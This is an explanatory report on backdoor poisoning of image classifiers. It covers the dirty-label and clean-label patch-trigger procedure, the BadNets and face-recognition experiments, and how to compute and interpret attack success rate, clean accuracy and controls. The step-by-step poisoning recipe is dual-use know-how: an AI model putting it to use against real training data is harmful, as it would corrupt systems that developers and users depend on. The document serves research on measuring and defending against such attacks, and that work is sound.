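# Measuring whether image classifiers learn patch-trigger backdoors from poisoned data, and how reliably

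## How poisoned training data puts a backdoor into an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of traffic sign. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label from the pixel values through many layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers collect thousands or millions of labelled images, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network's answers agree with the labels. The network learns to use whatever in the pixels helps to predict the label. For a stop sign, that may be the red octagon, but it may also include the grey sky if all the stop sign photos were taken on a cloudy day.

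An attacker who can get images into the training data can plant a backdoor by adding the same small patch of pixels to images that all carry the same label, so that the patch predicts the label. The trained network classifies ordinary images about as well as it otherwise would, but it assigns the attacker's label to images with the patch. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this backdoor poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and dates the first example to 2017. The patch is the *trigger*, and the class that the attacker wants is the *target class*. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) also lists triggers that are patterns blended into the picture and triggers that change from image to image, but a patch is the easiest kind to specify exactly.

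### The poisoning procedure

Take a training set of N labelled images. The standard attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker chooses M images, usually at random.
2. The attacker applies a trigger function T to each one. For a patch, T overwrites a small block of pixels and leaves the rest of the image alone.
3. The attacker sets the label of every stamped image to the target class t, whatever the image shows.
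4. The stamped images go in with the clean ones, either replacing their originals or as extra copies.
5. Someone, typically the victim, trains a network on the mixture in the ordinary way.

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), for example, includes networks trained on a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The poisoned images have a 3×3 white patch in the corner.

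M is the *poison count*. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training images that the attacker has altered, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) writes as M/N. This rate depends on whether the stamped images in step 4 replace the originals or are added to them. If the attacker replaces half of the originals, the rate is 50%. If they keep all the originals and add stamped copies of half of them, the poisoned images make up a third of the enlarged set. A reported rate of "50%" can therefore refer to different data in different papers.

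Steps 1 to 3 describe *dirty-label* poisoning, in which the altered images have the wrong labels. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker stamps only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. Someone inspecting the data finds a cat labelled "cat" with an odd mark in the corner, and *Checkerboard* (2026) notes that this match between image and label makes the poison harder to audit. It also makes the trigger harder to learn, because the network can already predict the label from the cat. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples to work.

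An attacker with access to the trained network can insert a backdoor more directly by editing the weights. NIST classifies this as model poisoning, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also separates it from data poisoning. This report covers whether a classifier learns the trigger from poisoned training data, so it leaves out weight editing, which can add a backdoor without that learning.

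### Why one network can fit both kinds of data

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows with the network's mistakes on the training images. With poison in the data, the total splits into two sums:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{x\in D_{\text{poison}}}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t\big)$$

Here f is the network with weights θ, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer on one image. The first sum is small when the network classifies images correctly, and the second is small when it answers t whenever the patch is present. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) write the loss in essentially this form in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* and call the two parts the clean task and the backdoor task. The training algorithm lowers the total without distinguishing between them.

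The two sums mostly don't conflict, because the patch distinguishes the two kinds of image. The network should label a dog without the patch as "dog" and a dog with it as t, so no input has to receive two labels. The network only needs some spare capacity to learn both, as *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) also points out.

Manoj and Blum (2021) formalize the idea of spare capacity as a theorem in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. If natural data vary along only some of the available directions, the weight along an unused direction has no effect on clean inputs. Training can therefore set that weight to push inputs with a trigger in that direction towards t without changing any clean answer. They describe the outcome as "learning two classifiers in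 one". More generally, they define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unnatural inputs that a family of classifiers can label arbitrarily without changing its answers on natural data.

The same analysis gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where ε is the failure rate that the attacker tolerates on triggered inputs, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and VC (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The size of the clean dataset does not appear. The poisoned share can therefore shrink towards zero as clean data accumulate, provided the count stays high enough. As a forecast the formula is useless for modern networks, whose VC dimension is so large that it would demand more poisoned images than most datasets contain.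 And the spare capacity is not guaranteed. Manoj and Blum also prove that a linear learner required to separate the classes by a wide margin cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned training set when the trigger is small compared with that margin.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes why poisoning hardly changes clean accuracy, using an exactly solved model with a single artificial neuron and two classes of Gaussian data. The poison shifts the decision boundary slightly, which helps one clean class about as much as it hurts the other. The net change in clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoning rate, so a tenfold lower rate makes the change a hundredfold smaller. Seddik and Seddik also find that models which adapt their internal features during training, as real networks do, need a weaker trigger than models with frozen features. They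 see the same gap in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image sets. Because the solved model has only one neuron, its exact exponents are less likely to hold for deep networks than the direction of the effect.

In Seddik and Seddik's model, a classifier trained on clean data will already respond to the trigger if the trigger resembles the target class, and they say that "this is not a backdoor". To rule this out when measuring a backdoor, one needs a *clean control model*, a network trained in the same way on the same data without the poison. The best controls also share the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, every backdoored network is the "twin" of a clean one with the same architecture, training settings and seed, so only the poisoned data differ.

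Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For six of the attacks, including the patch attack, the average loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean images fell slowly. They trained without data augmentation (the usual random shifts and flips of training images) because, they said, it hinders the backdoor, so the loss on poisoned images fell this fast under conditions that favour the attack.

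A network can reach a low loss on the poisoned training images either by learning the rule "patch means class t" or by memorising each image. Only the rule carries over to new images, so a low loss alone doesn't show that the network has a backdoor. A serious test therefore stamps the trigger on images that weren't in the training data.

### The BadNets experiments

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the method and its two basic measurements. The paper considers a customer who pays another company to train a network and then tests it on a private set of clean images. For the attack to succeed, the network must pass that test and still misclassify triggered images. The paper therefore measures the network's error on clean images, compared with that of an honestly trained network, and its error on triggered images, scored against the attacker's label. Later work reports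 these as *clean accuracy* and *attack success rate*, which is roughly the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class.

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The network was a standard one, with two convolutional layers that scan the image for local patterns and two fully connected layers. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in every original image. They added copies stamped with a trigger to the training set and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with the single-pixel trigger. The error on triggered images never exceeded 0.09%. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues report an error on clean images of between 0.45%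 and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for a network trained without poisoned data. In a harder variant, the trigger had to turn every digit into the next one up. The error averaged 0.56% on triggered images and was 0.48% on clean images, slightly below the 0.50% for the network trained without poisoned data.

These nearly perfect scores came from a nearly ideal trigger, a bright pixel that is always in the same spot, where no clean image has one. The smallest poisoned share in the comparison of rates was 10%, which is large. Some of the attacks also required changing the learning step size or the number of images per training step before the training error would converge. That was fair in this scenario, where the attacker runs the training, but an attacker who can only contribute data can't make those changes.

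The second experiment, which was closer to a real application, used a detection network trained on 8,612 US traffic images to find signs and sort them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower), pasted digitally near the bottom of the sign and scaled in proportion to the sign. The attackers relabelled stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

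| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs (%) | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs (%) | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues describe the backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean images as comparable to that of a network trained on clean data, which is true for two of the stickers. The average mostly hides a drop of 4 to 12 points in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class (middle column). They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph shows that this can happen but not how often.

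In a further variant, stickered signs received a random wrong label. The backdoored network classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. The control network, which had no backdoor, classified 82.0% of them correctly, down from 90.0% on clean signs. The sticker therefore lowers accuracy somewhat even without a backdoor, and a careful measurement of the backdoor's effect has to subtract that drop.

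The third experiment in *BadNets* tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. A user downloads the poisoned US network, keeps its convolutional layers, and retrains the rest on clean images of Swedish signs. The abstract reports an average drop in accuracy of 25% when the trigger is present, but that figure includes the effect of editing the network's weights. With poisoning and retraining alone, the Swedish network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, a gap of about 13 points. An unpoisoned network retrained the same way scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so poisoning alone lowered accuracy on triggered signs by about 9 points. In a further step called backdoor strengthening, Gu and colleagues found the neurons in the US network that respond to the trigger and multiplied their incoming weights by 20 before handing the network over. Accuracy on triggered signs then fell to 45.1%,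 which is 25 points below the unpoisoned network, and accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%.

### Fifty-seven images among 600,000

In *BadNets* the attacker controls the training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a weaker attacker who has no knowledge of the network, has no access to the rest of the training data, and can contribute only a handful of images. They attacked a face recognition network for 1,283 people, with a dataset of around 600,000 images. The trigger was a pair of glasses drawn onto the face. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 90%, counting an attack as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 0.85. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, against 97.83% for the clean control. Faces with other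 glasses, which they tested as wrong keys, were never classified as the target person.

Fifty-seven poisoned images out of 600,000 is less than 0.01%. People remember this figure, but it makes the attack look slightly more impressive than it is. The dataset has 1,283 people, so the average person has fewer than 500 images, and the poison makes up about a tenth of the images labelled as the target person.

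The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. In one version, Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the training images and fully visible at test time. With 57 poisoned images, the purple sunglasses still had an attack success rate above 90%, while large black-framed glasses reached 7.25%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

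### Whether a backdoor is learned, and how consistently

The black frames had poor *learnability* because training on those 57 images did not produce a backdoor that works on unseen faces. Training on 577 images did, with a success rate over 90%. *Reliability* is a separate property. It describes how consistently the classifier learns the backdoor across training runs and how consistently the backdoor activates once learned.

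Chen and colleagues found that activation varied from person to person when they photographed five friends wearing real glasses, from five angles each. For two of the friends, 40 poisoned images were enough for the sunglasses to activate the backdoor in every photograph, but for the other three, 200 were not. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports that the success rate of the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 varied by less than half a percentage point across training runs with five different seeds. Those runs used a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 2,500 images, which makes the trigger easy to learn, so they give little evidence of how reliably a model would learn it from 50.

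Different patterns of failure can produce the same success rate. An average of 90% over ten training runs may mean that every run produced a backdoor that works 90% of the time, that nine runs produced a backdoor that always works and the tenth produced none, or that all ten backdoors work except on photographs taken from the side.

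## Computing attack success rate and clean accuracy

To compute attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, the evaluator counts a trained classifier's answers on images it has not seen. Standard datasets include a test set for this purpose. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

1. Keep the test images out of training, along with their correct labels.
2. Copy every test image and stamp the trigger on the copy.
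3. Run the classifier on the originals and on the stamped copies, and record the class it assigns to each.
4. Count the correct answers on the originals, which gives clean accuracy, and the stamped copies assigned to the target class, which gives ASR.

The trigger in step 2 can differ from the one in the training data. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* compares ten attacks, including Adap-Patch, which uses a much stronger trigger at test time than in training. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared change this trigger makes to the pixels is about ten times as large in the test images as in the poisoned training images. An ASR figure therefore applies to one test trigger, and a paper should specify which one it used.

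### Which images to count

The usual formula leaves out images that belong to the target class:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{number of test images with } y\neq t \text{ and } f(T(x))=t}{\text{number of test images with } y\neq t}$$

Here x is a test image, y its correct label, t the target class, T the trigger function and f the classifier. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) defines the same quantity as a probability, given that y is not t. *SAGE* (2026), a study of cleaning poisoned training sets, describes it as a count over the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the target class.

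The attack success rate excludes images whose true class is the target class, because labeling them correctly would count as a successful attack. If the target class is "cat", a classifier that ignores the patch will still label a stamped cat as "cat".

Some studies count all the test images anyway. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored models to compare trigger sizes, positions and colours. They define ASR as the number of successful attacks on a fully triggered dataset divided by the dataset's total size, and don't mention excluding the target class.

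Suppose a model that learned nothing from the poison is tested on CIFAR-10. It assigns 45 of the 9,000 non-target test images to the target class by ordinary error, and correctly assigns 950 of the 1,000 target images. Its ASR is 45/9,000, or 0.5%, over non-target images and 995/10,000, or 9.95%, over all images. The table adds two hypothetical models that did learn the trigger.

| Model | Non-target images sent to t (of 9,000) | Target images sent to t (of 1,000) | ASR over non-target images | ASR over all images |
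|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned nothing | 45 | 950 | 0.5% | 9.95% |
| Learned the trigger partly | 4,500 | 980 | 50% | 54.8% |
| Learned the trigger well | 8,910 | 1,000 | 99% | 99.1% |

Counting all images raises the failed attack's success rate by more than nine points and the strong attack's by a tenth of a point. The choice therefore hardly matters for papers that report rates near 100%, but it matters a great deal when searching for the smallest number of poisoned images that produces a backdoor, because success rates there are low.

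An online tutorial that reimplements the attack of Gu and colleagues shows the same effect in a real network. With zero as the target class, a network trained on unpoisoned MNIST digits had an "attack success" of 9.95% over all stamped digits, coincidentally the same figure as in the example. After training with poisoned data, the figure was 100%. According to the tutorial, a perfectly accurate clean model scores 1/C when there are C equally large classes. This floor is 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). When classes differ in size, as in the German traffic-sign set GTSRB, the floor is the target class's share of the test images.

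### How failed attacks look in published results

Abad and colleagues report an ASR of "around 10%" for several failed attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including AlexNet on MNIST with patches 4% or 6% as wide as the image. On Tiny ImageNet, they report "around 0%" for most patches in the corners. If the ASR includes test images from the target class, both figures describe a model that ignores the patch, because those images make up about 10% of a test set with ten classes and 0.5% of one with two hundred. The lower figure would then not mean that corner patches fail more completely on Tiny ImageNet.

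This reading of their denominator is an inference, and one remark in the paper doesn't fit it. Abad and colleagues report an ASR of nearly 0% when most of AlexNet's layers are frozen, with MNIST and CIFAR-10 as examples. An average over all images could only be that low if the patch also made the model misclassify images from the target class.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* reports much lower ASRs for failed attacks. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, three attacks have ASRs of 0.565%, 1.02% and 1.81%, while the models' clean accuracy is 87% to 88%. A model that ignored the trigger would score about 9% if the test included images from the target class, so these ASRs must exclude those images. An ASR of 1% here therefore means much the same as one of 10% in Abad and colleagues' results.

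If the denominator excludes target-class images, an ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10 means that the classifier assigned 900 of the 9,000 test images from other classes to the target class. The model may have a weak backdoor, or the patch may simply resemble the target class, which a comparison with a clean control model can reveal. When a paper doesn't state its denominator, the lowest ASRs in its tables are often the best clue. If failed attacks have ASRs near 1/C, where C is the number of classes, the denominator probably includes target-class images.

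### Counting only images that the model first gets right

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, restrict the count further. They compare ordinary neural networks with neuro-symbolic systems, in which a network recognises something in an image and fixed logical rules work out the final answer. Their formula keeps only non-target test cases that the backdoored model answers correctly before the trigger goes on:

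$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{correct}}=\frac{\text{number with } y\neq t,\ f(x)=y \text{ and } f(T(x))=t}{\text{number with } y\neq t \text{ and } f(x)=y}$$

The purpose is to exclude errors unrelated to the backdoor. If the model in the CIFAR-10 example already assigned all 45 stray images to the target class without the patch, they would drop out of the count, and ASR would fall from 0.5% to zero.

The restriction can matter more when the classifier is less accurate. If a is the share of non-target images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, the two versions of ASR can differ by at most 1 − a. At 98% accuracy, that is two percentage points. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports a clean accuracy of 57.81% for a normally trained network on Tiny ImageNet, and for a model like that the limit is about 42 points. The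 real gap is likely to be much smaller. The restricted version probably tends to be lower, because the patch should change a prediction more easily when the evidence for the right class was already weak.

A drawback is that each model now has its own set of test images. A model that has become worse at hard images is no longer tested on them with the trigger on. To compare two models on the same images, an evaluator can use only those that both classify correctly.

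A paper's code may not follow its printed formula. In one of Corallo and colleagues' tasks, the model sees a handwritten digit, receives a second digit as a number, and has to give the sum. The FTrojan attack failed on this task, with ASRs on the ordinary network of 1.0%, 10.2% and 5.9% for target sums of 0, 9 and 13. Of the hundred possible pairs of digits, 1, 10 and 6 have those sums. When the task was multiplication, the ASR for a target of 0 was 19.0%, and 19 of the hundred pairs have a product of 0. By the formula, a model that ignored the trigger should score close to zero in all four cases. The close match between the ASRs and the shares of pairs strongly suggests that the ASRs include cases whose correct answer was already the target.

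Corallo and colleagues also measure untargeted attacks, where any change from a right answer to a wrong one counts as a success. That would be a poor measure of a patch backdoor with a fixed target class, because it would also count any errors the patch causes merely by covering part of the object.

### One source class, and triggered images that go elsewhere

Some attacks are meant to work on only one source class, like the stickered stop signs in the BadNets experiments, and ASR is then computed on that class alone. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) uses the 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images of a single class and measures how often a model trained on clean labels classifies them as the target when the trigger is added. The rate is 0.1% for trucks with the target "deer", but 6.1% for dogs with the target "cat", because even a clean model confuses dogs with cats. An ASR of 7%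 would therefore be almost entirely due to the attack for trucks, but almost entirely due to ordinary confusion for dogs. Averaging over nine source classes hides such differences, so a table of ASR by source class is worth including even for an attack meant to work on every class.

ASR also does not measure how the model classifies the triggered images that do not go to the target class. Wu and colleagues therefore report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still assigns to their original class. They note that ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, but this is guaranteed only if images from the target class are left out. Otherwise, if the target class is "cat", a triggered cat image labelled "cat" counts towards both. In the CIFAR-10 example, a model that learned no backdoor and has 95% accuracy on triggered images would have an ASR of 9.95% and a robust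 accuracy of 95%, which add up to 104.95%. A sum above 100% in a published table is therefore another sign that the target class was included.

The gap between the sum and 1 is the share of triggered images assigned to neither their true class nor the target class. Wu and colleagues examined this gap after applying defences to backdoored models. It was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew with the number of classes, through GTSRB and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. They interpret the gap as a measure of how well a defence restores the correct prediction, rather than just preventing the target one. In a model with no defence, a large gap would suggest that the patch disturbs recognition without reliably producing the target class.

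### Clean accuracy and its drop

Clean accuracy is the share of unstamped test images, from all classes, that the model classifies correctly. On its own, it mostly reflects the network and the dataset. The *clean accuracy drop* measures the poison's effect. It is the clean control model's accuracy minus the backdoored model's accuracy on the same images.

Papers differ on the sign of the drop in clean accuracy. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) defines "ACC Drop" as the backdoored model's accuracy minus the clean model's, so a loss of accuracy is negative and a higher value is better for the attacker. A value of −0.5 in that paper would be 0.5 in papers that subtract in the opposite order.

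When stamped images replace their originals, the backdoored model trains on fewer clean images than the control, and that alone can lower its clean accuracy. This hardly matters at a poisoning rate of 1%, but the backdoored twins in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* have rates drawn at random between 5% and 50%. Near 50%, about half of the training images no longer have correct labels, so the drop in clean accuracy reflects both the missing clean images and the added poisoned ones.

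Most reported drops in clean accuracy are small. Abad and colleagues trained with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2% and found drops of less than one point in nearly every combination of network and dataset. The exception was ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 83.96% to 81.90% at the highest rate. On MNIST, the backdoored VGG networks were slightly more accurate than the clean ones.

A small drop in clean accuracy shows that the attack is hard to notice for someone who tests the model on clean images, as the customer in BadNets does. It doesn't show that the trigger works, because clean accuracy would also barely change if the network ignored the poison. Abad and colleagues' averages pool models trained with different patch sizes, positions and colours, so they include many models in which the attack failed.

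*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* reports that on Imagenette, with 0.3% of the training images poisoned, the BadNets patch and Adap-Patch both produced a model with 88.1% clean accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the clean model. The ASR was 86.7% for BadNets and 0.565% for Adap-Patch, so clean accuracy could not be used to tell which of the two models had a backdoor.

Corallo and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. The clean accuracy of their ordinary networks stayed at about 98% whether ASR was 99.9% or 1%. In one setting with a patch trigger, ASR averaged 59.9% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 48.9 points. Three runs with a nearly perfect backdoor and two with none would give those numbers. Clean accuracy in the same five runs varied by only 0.3 points.

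A large drop in clean accuracy doesn't show that the trigger works either. WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch, lowered clean accuracy on Imagenette by 8.6 points at the 0.3% poisoning rate but reached an ASR of only 61.0%. BadNets at 5% reached an ASR of 100% with no drop in clean accuracy.

ASR is hard to interpret without clean accuracy, since a classifier can stop responding to the trigger simply because it has become bad at classifying. *SAGE* compares several defences against clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. The defence FLARE has the lowest ASR on three of the four attacks, but its models classify only 46% to 55% of clean images correctly, compared with 93% to 95% for the paper's own method.

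### Losses within single classes

Clean accuracy is an average over classes, and an average can hide a large loss in one of them. If the C classes have equally many test images, and one class loses d percentage points while the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by

$$\frac{d}{C}$$

points. A loss of 30 points in one class lowers the average by 3 points on CIFAR-10, by 0.3 on CIFAR-100 and by 0.15 on Tiny ImageNet. When classes differ in size, the loss counts in proportion to the class's share of the test images, so a rare traffic sign can become almost unrecognisable without much effect on the total. Gains elsewhere can also cancel a loss completely.

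After dirty-label poisoning, the target class's clean accuracy is the natural one to check first, because the attacker has added images of other things to that class, as with the speed-limit signs in BadNets. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) routinely reports this figure alongside overall clean accuracy. With 1% of CIFAR-10 training images altered and an ASR above 90%, neither accuracy changed noticeably. The check needs no extra measurements, since the results for each class are already in the data. Wu and colleagues' software includes a confusion matrix, which gives the same information in more detail by showing how often the model assigns images of each class to each other class.

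Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, studied how much these averages hide in models that have undergone repair. A repair method modifies a backdoored network to remove the backdoor, usually using a small set of trusted clean images. Song and colleagues applied six such methods to networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB with three kinds of trigger. From each repair run they kept the version with the highest overall clean accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%, as a conventional evaluation would. They then compared the accuracy of each class before and after repair.

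In their most striking example, a CIFAR-100 network had a backdoor whose trigger changes from image to image. A repair method called D3, which pushes the weights away from their backdoored values, reduced ASR to 0.05%, or about 5 of the 9,900 non-target images, and overall clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points. The repair succeeded by both of the usual measures, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy in each of three repetitions. That loss lowered the average by only a quarter of a point, and gains in other classes more than made up for it.

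The patch trigger, a white 3×3 square in the corner, produced an even larger loss. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which removes neurons that are especially sensitive to small disturbances, lowered the overall accuracy of the CIFAR-100 network by 1.91 points and the accuracy of its worst class by 52 points. That class was the target class in all three repetitions. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, however, the target class was never the one that lost most, so checking it alone would have missed the worst damage.

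Worst-class figures need some caution because each is the most extreme of many noisy numbers. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so each image changes a class's accuracy by a full point. If two equally good models disagree on a few images in every class, one of the hundred classes will probably appear to lose several points by chance. Some of the smaller losses that Song and colleagues report, such as 9.67 points in a case where overall accuracy rose by 5.17, may be partly due to chance. Losses of 25 or 52 points are much too large to be explained this way. Song and colleagues also average the losses over the worst-affected fifth of the classes, which is less sensitive to a single outlier and gives 11.13 points for the D3 example.

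Weighting every class equally, a common remedy for unequal class sizes, does not solve the problem. On CIFAR-100 it changes nothing, because the classes are already equal in size. On GTSRB, where class sizes vary, Song and colleagues recalculated the overall change in accuracy with equal weights, and the result differed from the original by less than half a point on average. Equally weighted accuracy stayed level or rose after repair in 14 of 16 cases, but the worst-affected fifth of the classes lost accuracy in all 16.

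Song and colleagues compared each backdoored network with its own repaired version, so the losses they found come from repair, not poisoning. But the same arithmetic applies to any difference between two clean accuracies, including the drop from a clean control model to a backdoored one. On CIFAR-10, a drop of 0.4 points may mean that every class lost 0.4 points, or that the target class lost 4 and the other nine lost nothing. With 200 equally sized classes, a single class losing 80 points could produce the same drop.

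## Deciding whether the backdoor was learned

A poisoned model can send 62% of stamped test images to the target class without having learned the trigger from the poisoned data. The patch may cause misclassifications by hiding part of the object, or it may look like something from the target class. The model may also favour that class on every image, stamped or not. If the test set includes training images or duplicates of them, the model may have memorised individual poisoned images.

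### Two models, two sets of images

Running the poisoned model and its clean control on the same images, once without the trigger patch and once with it, can distinguish between most of these explanations. Suppose we run both models on the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the target class t.

| Model | Plain images sent to t | Stamped images sent to t | Change caused by the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
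| Clean control | 45 (0.5%) | 270 (3%) | 2.5 points |
| Poisoned | 63 (0.7%) | 5,580 (62%) | 61.3 points |

The control never saw the poison, so its 2.5 points are the patch's own effect, whether the patch covers the object or resembles the target class. The column for plain images shows any general preference for t. Subtracting one change from the other gives the part that the poison accounts for:

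$$(62-0.7)-(3-0.5)=58.8\ \text{points}$$

The simpler difference, 62 − 3 = 59, is almost the same here because both models rarely misclassify plain images as t. If the poisoned model misclassified 30% of plain images as t, the simpler difference would still be 59 points, but the full calculation would give 29.5.

With 9,000 images, the standard error from counting is only about 0.2 points for a rate of 3% and 0.5 points for a rate of 62%. Clean models trained with different seeds may differ by more than that, so a single clean control model is enough to interpret a gap of 59 points but not a gap of one point.

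Subtracting the clean control's rate also limits how large an effect can be measured. If the control already classifies 80% of stamped images as t, even a perfect backdoor can add only 20 percentage points. A better solution is to choose a trigger that doesn't change the control's predictions.

How much useful information a patch hides depends on the patch and the image. The stickers in the BadNets experiments reduced accuracy even for a network without a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) added a trigger and false labels to 1.5% of CIFAR-10. The poisoned model correctly classified 86.6% of images without the trigger and 19.9% of images with it. After the researchers removed suspicious training images and retrained the model, the figures were 85.05% and 85.06%, so the trigger hid nothing the model needed.

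### Other patches on the poisoned model

The clean control cannot show whether the poisoned model responds to the trigger's pattern or to any patch in that corner, because the control was trained without patched images. The evaluator can test this by stamping the test images with a different pattern of the same size, position and contrast, then running the poisoned model on them. If the model assigns 4% of them to the target class, the pattern matters, but if it assigns 58%, the model has learned something like "a patch in the corner means t". That is still a backdoor caused by the poison, but its rule is looser than the attacker intended. Patches that share only the trigger's colour or only its shape can narrow the rule down further.

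A backdoor normally responds to slightly altered versions of its trigger as well as the exact one. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) assumes that a trigger still works after sufficiently small changes, since a practical attack has to survive resizing and JPEG compression. *BELT* (2023) calls an altered trigger that still activates the backdoor a "fuzzy trigger". It measures *exclusivity*, which is how specific the backdoor is to its own trigger, by taking the largest alteration the trigger can undergo and still work, then adjusting for the trigger's number of pixels and range of values.

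These definitions concern variations on the attacker's trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, looked for triggers without knowing the original.

1. They placed a noise-removing network in front of the poisoned classifier and averaged its answers over many noisy copies of each image. This makes the combined classifier harder to fool with small changes.
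2. They altered test images until this sturdier version misclassified them. In poisoned classifiers, the altered images often contained dense spots of colour.
3. A person picked out a suspicious spot and either cropped it or made a plain patch in its colour.
4. They stamped the new patch, 30×30 pixels in size, on other test images and ran the original classifier.

The researchers trained six poisoned classifiers on ImageNet photographs, and on all six their best patch had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the attacker's trigger. On a five-class model poisoned with the BadNets attack, the best patch had an ASR of 89.2%, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's trigger and 11.0% for patches cropped at random from the altered images. In another test, the attacker's trigger was black and white, like the pandas the model had to recognise. It reached 75.8%, while two noisy patches that looked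 nothing like it reached 88.6% and 83.0%.

Sun and colleagues also tested classifiers from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and poisoned models for evaluating defences. They show results for eight poisoned TrojAI classifiers, and for each one the best of four alternative triggers reached an attack success rate of 100%. In a larger sample of 20 classifiers from each of four TrojAI rounds, the average attack success rate ranged from 98.8% in the simplest round to 82.2% in the most complex.

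The 100% figures are the best of four attempts, so they overstate how well a typical alternative trigger works. Sun and colleagues also didn't know the exact original triggers in TrojAI, so those results can't show how much the alternatives differed from them. The ImageNet experiments are better evidence of that difference.

Almost any classifier can be fooled by a patch designed against it, so this kind of test needs clean controls too. In a user study on TrojAI models, patches that participants built with the method succeeded on 97% of images with poisoned classifiers and 6% with clean ones. Random crops succeeded on 8% and 3%, respectively. The separate results for two clean TrojAI classifiers are less reassuring because Sun and colleagues report only that these models classified more than half of the stamped images correctly.

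The user study also shows a limit of the other-pattern control, which can only show that not every patch triggers the backdoor. A success rate of 8% for a random patch doesn't establish that a model responds only to the attacker's trigger, because people found other patches that worked on the same kind of model 97% of the time. This makes sense because the training loss includes clean images and images with the attacker's trigger but none with other patches, so nothing in training penalises the model for learning a broader rule.

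### Memorising images or learning the patch

To check for memorisation, the evaluator compares the success rate on the poisoned training images with the rate on held-out images with the same trigger. The held-out images should come from the same source classes in the same proportions. If the rates were 99% on training images and 3% on held-out ones, with a clean control also at 3%, the model would have memorised its poisoned examples without learning a usable trigger. If the rates were 99% and 62%, it would have learned a rule that works on many new images but not all.

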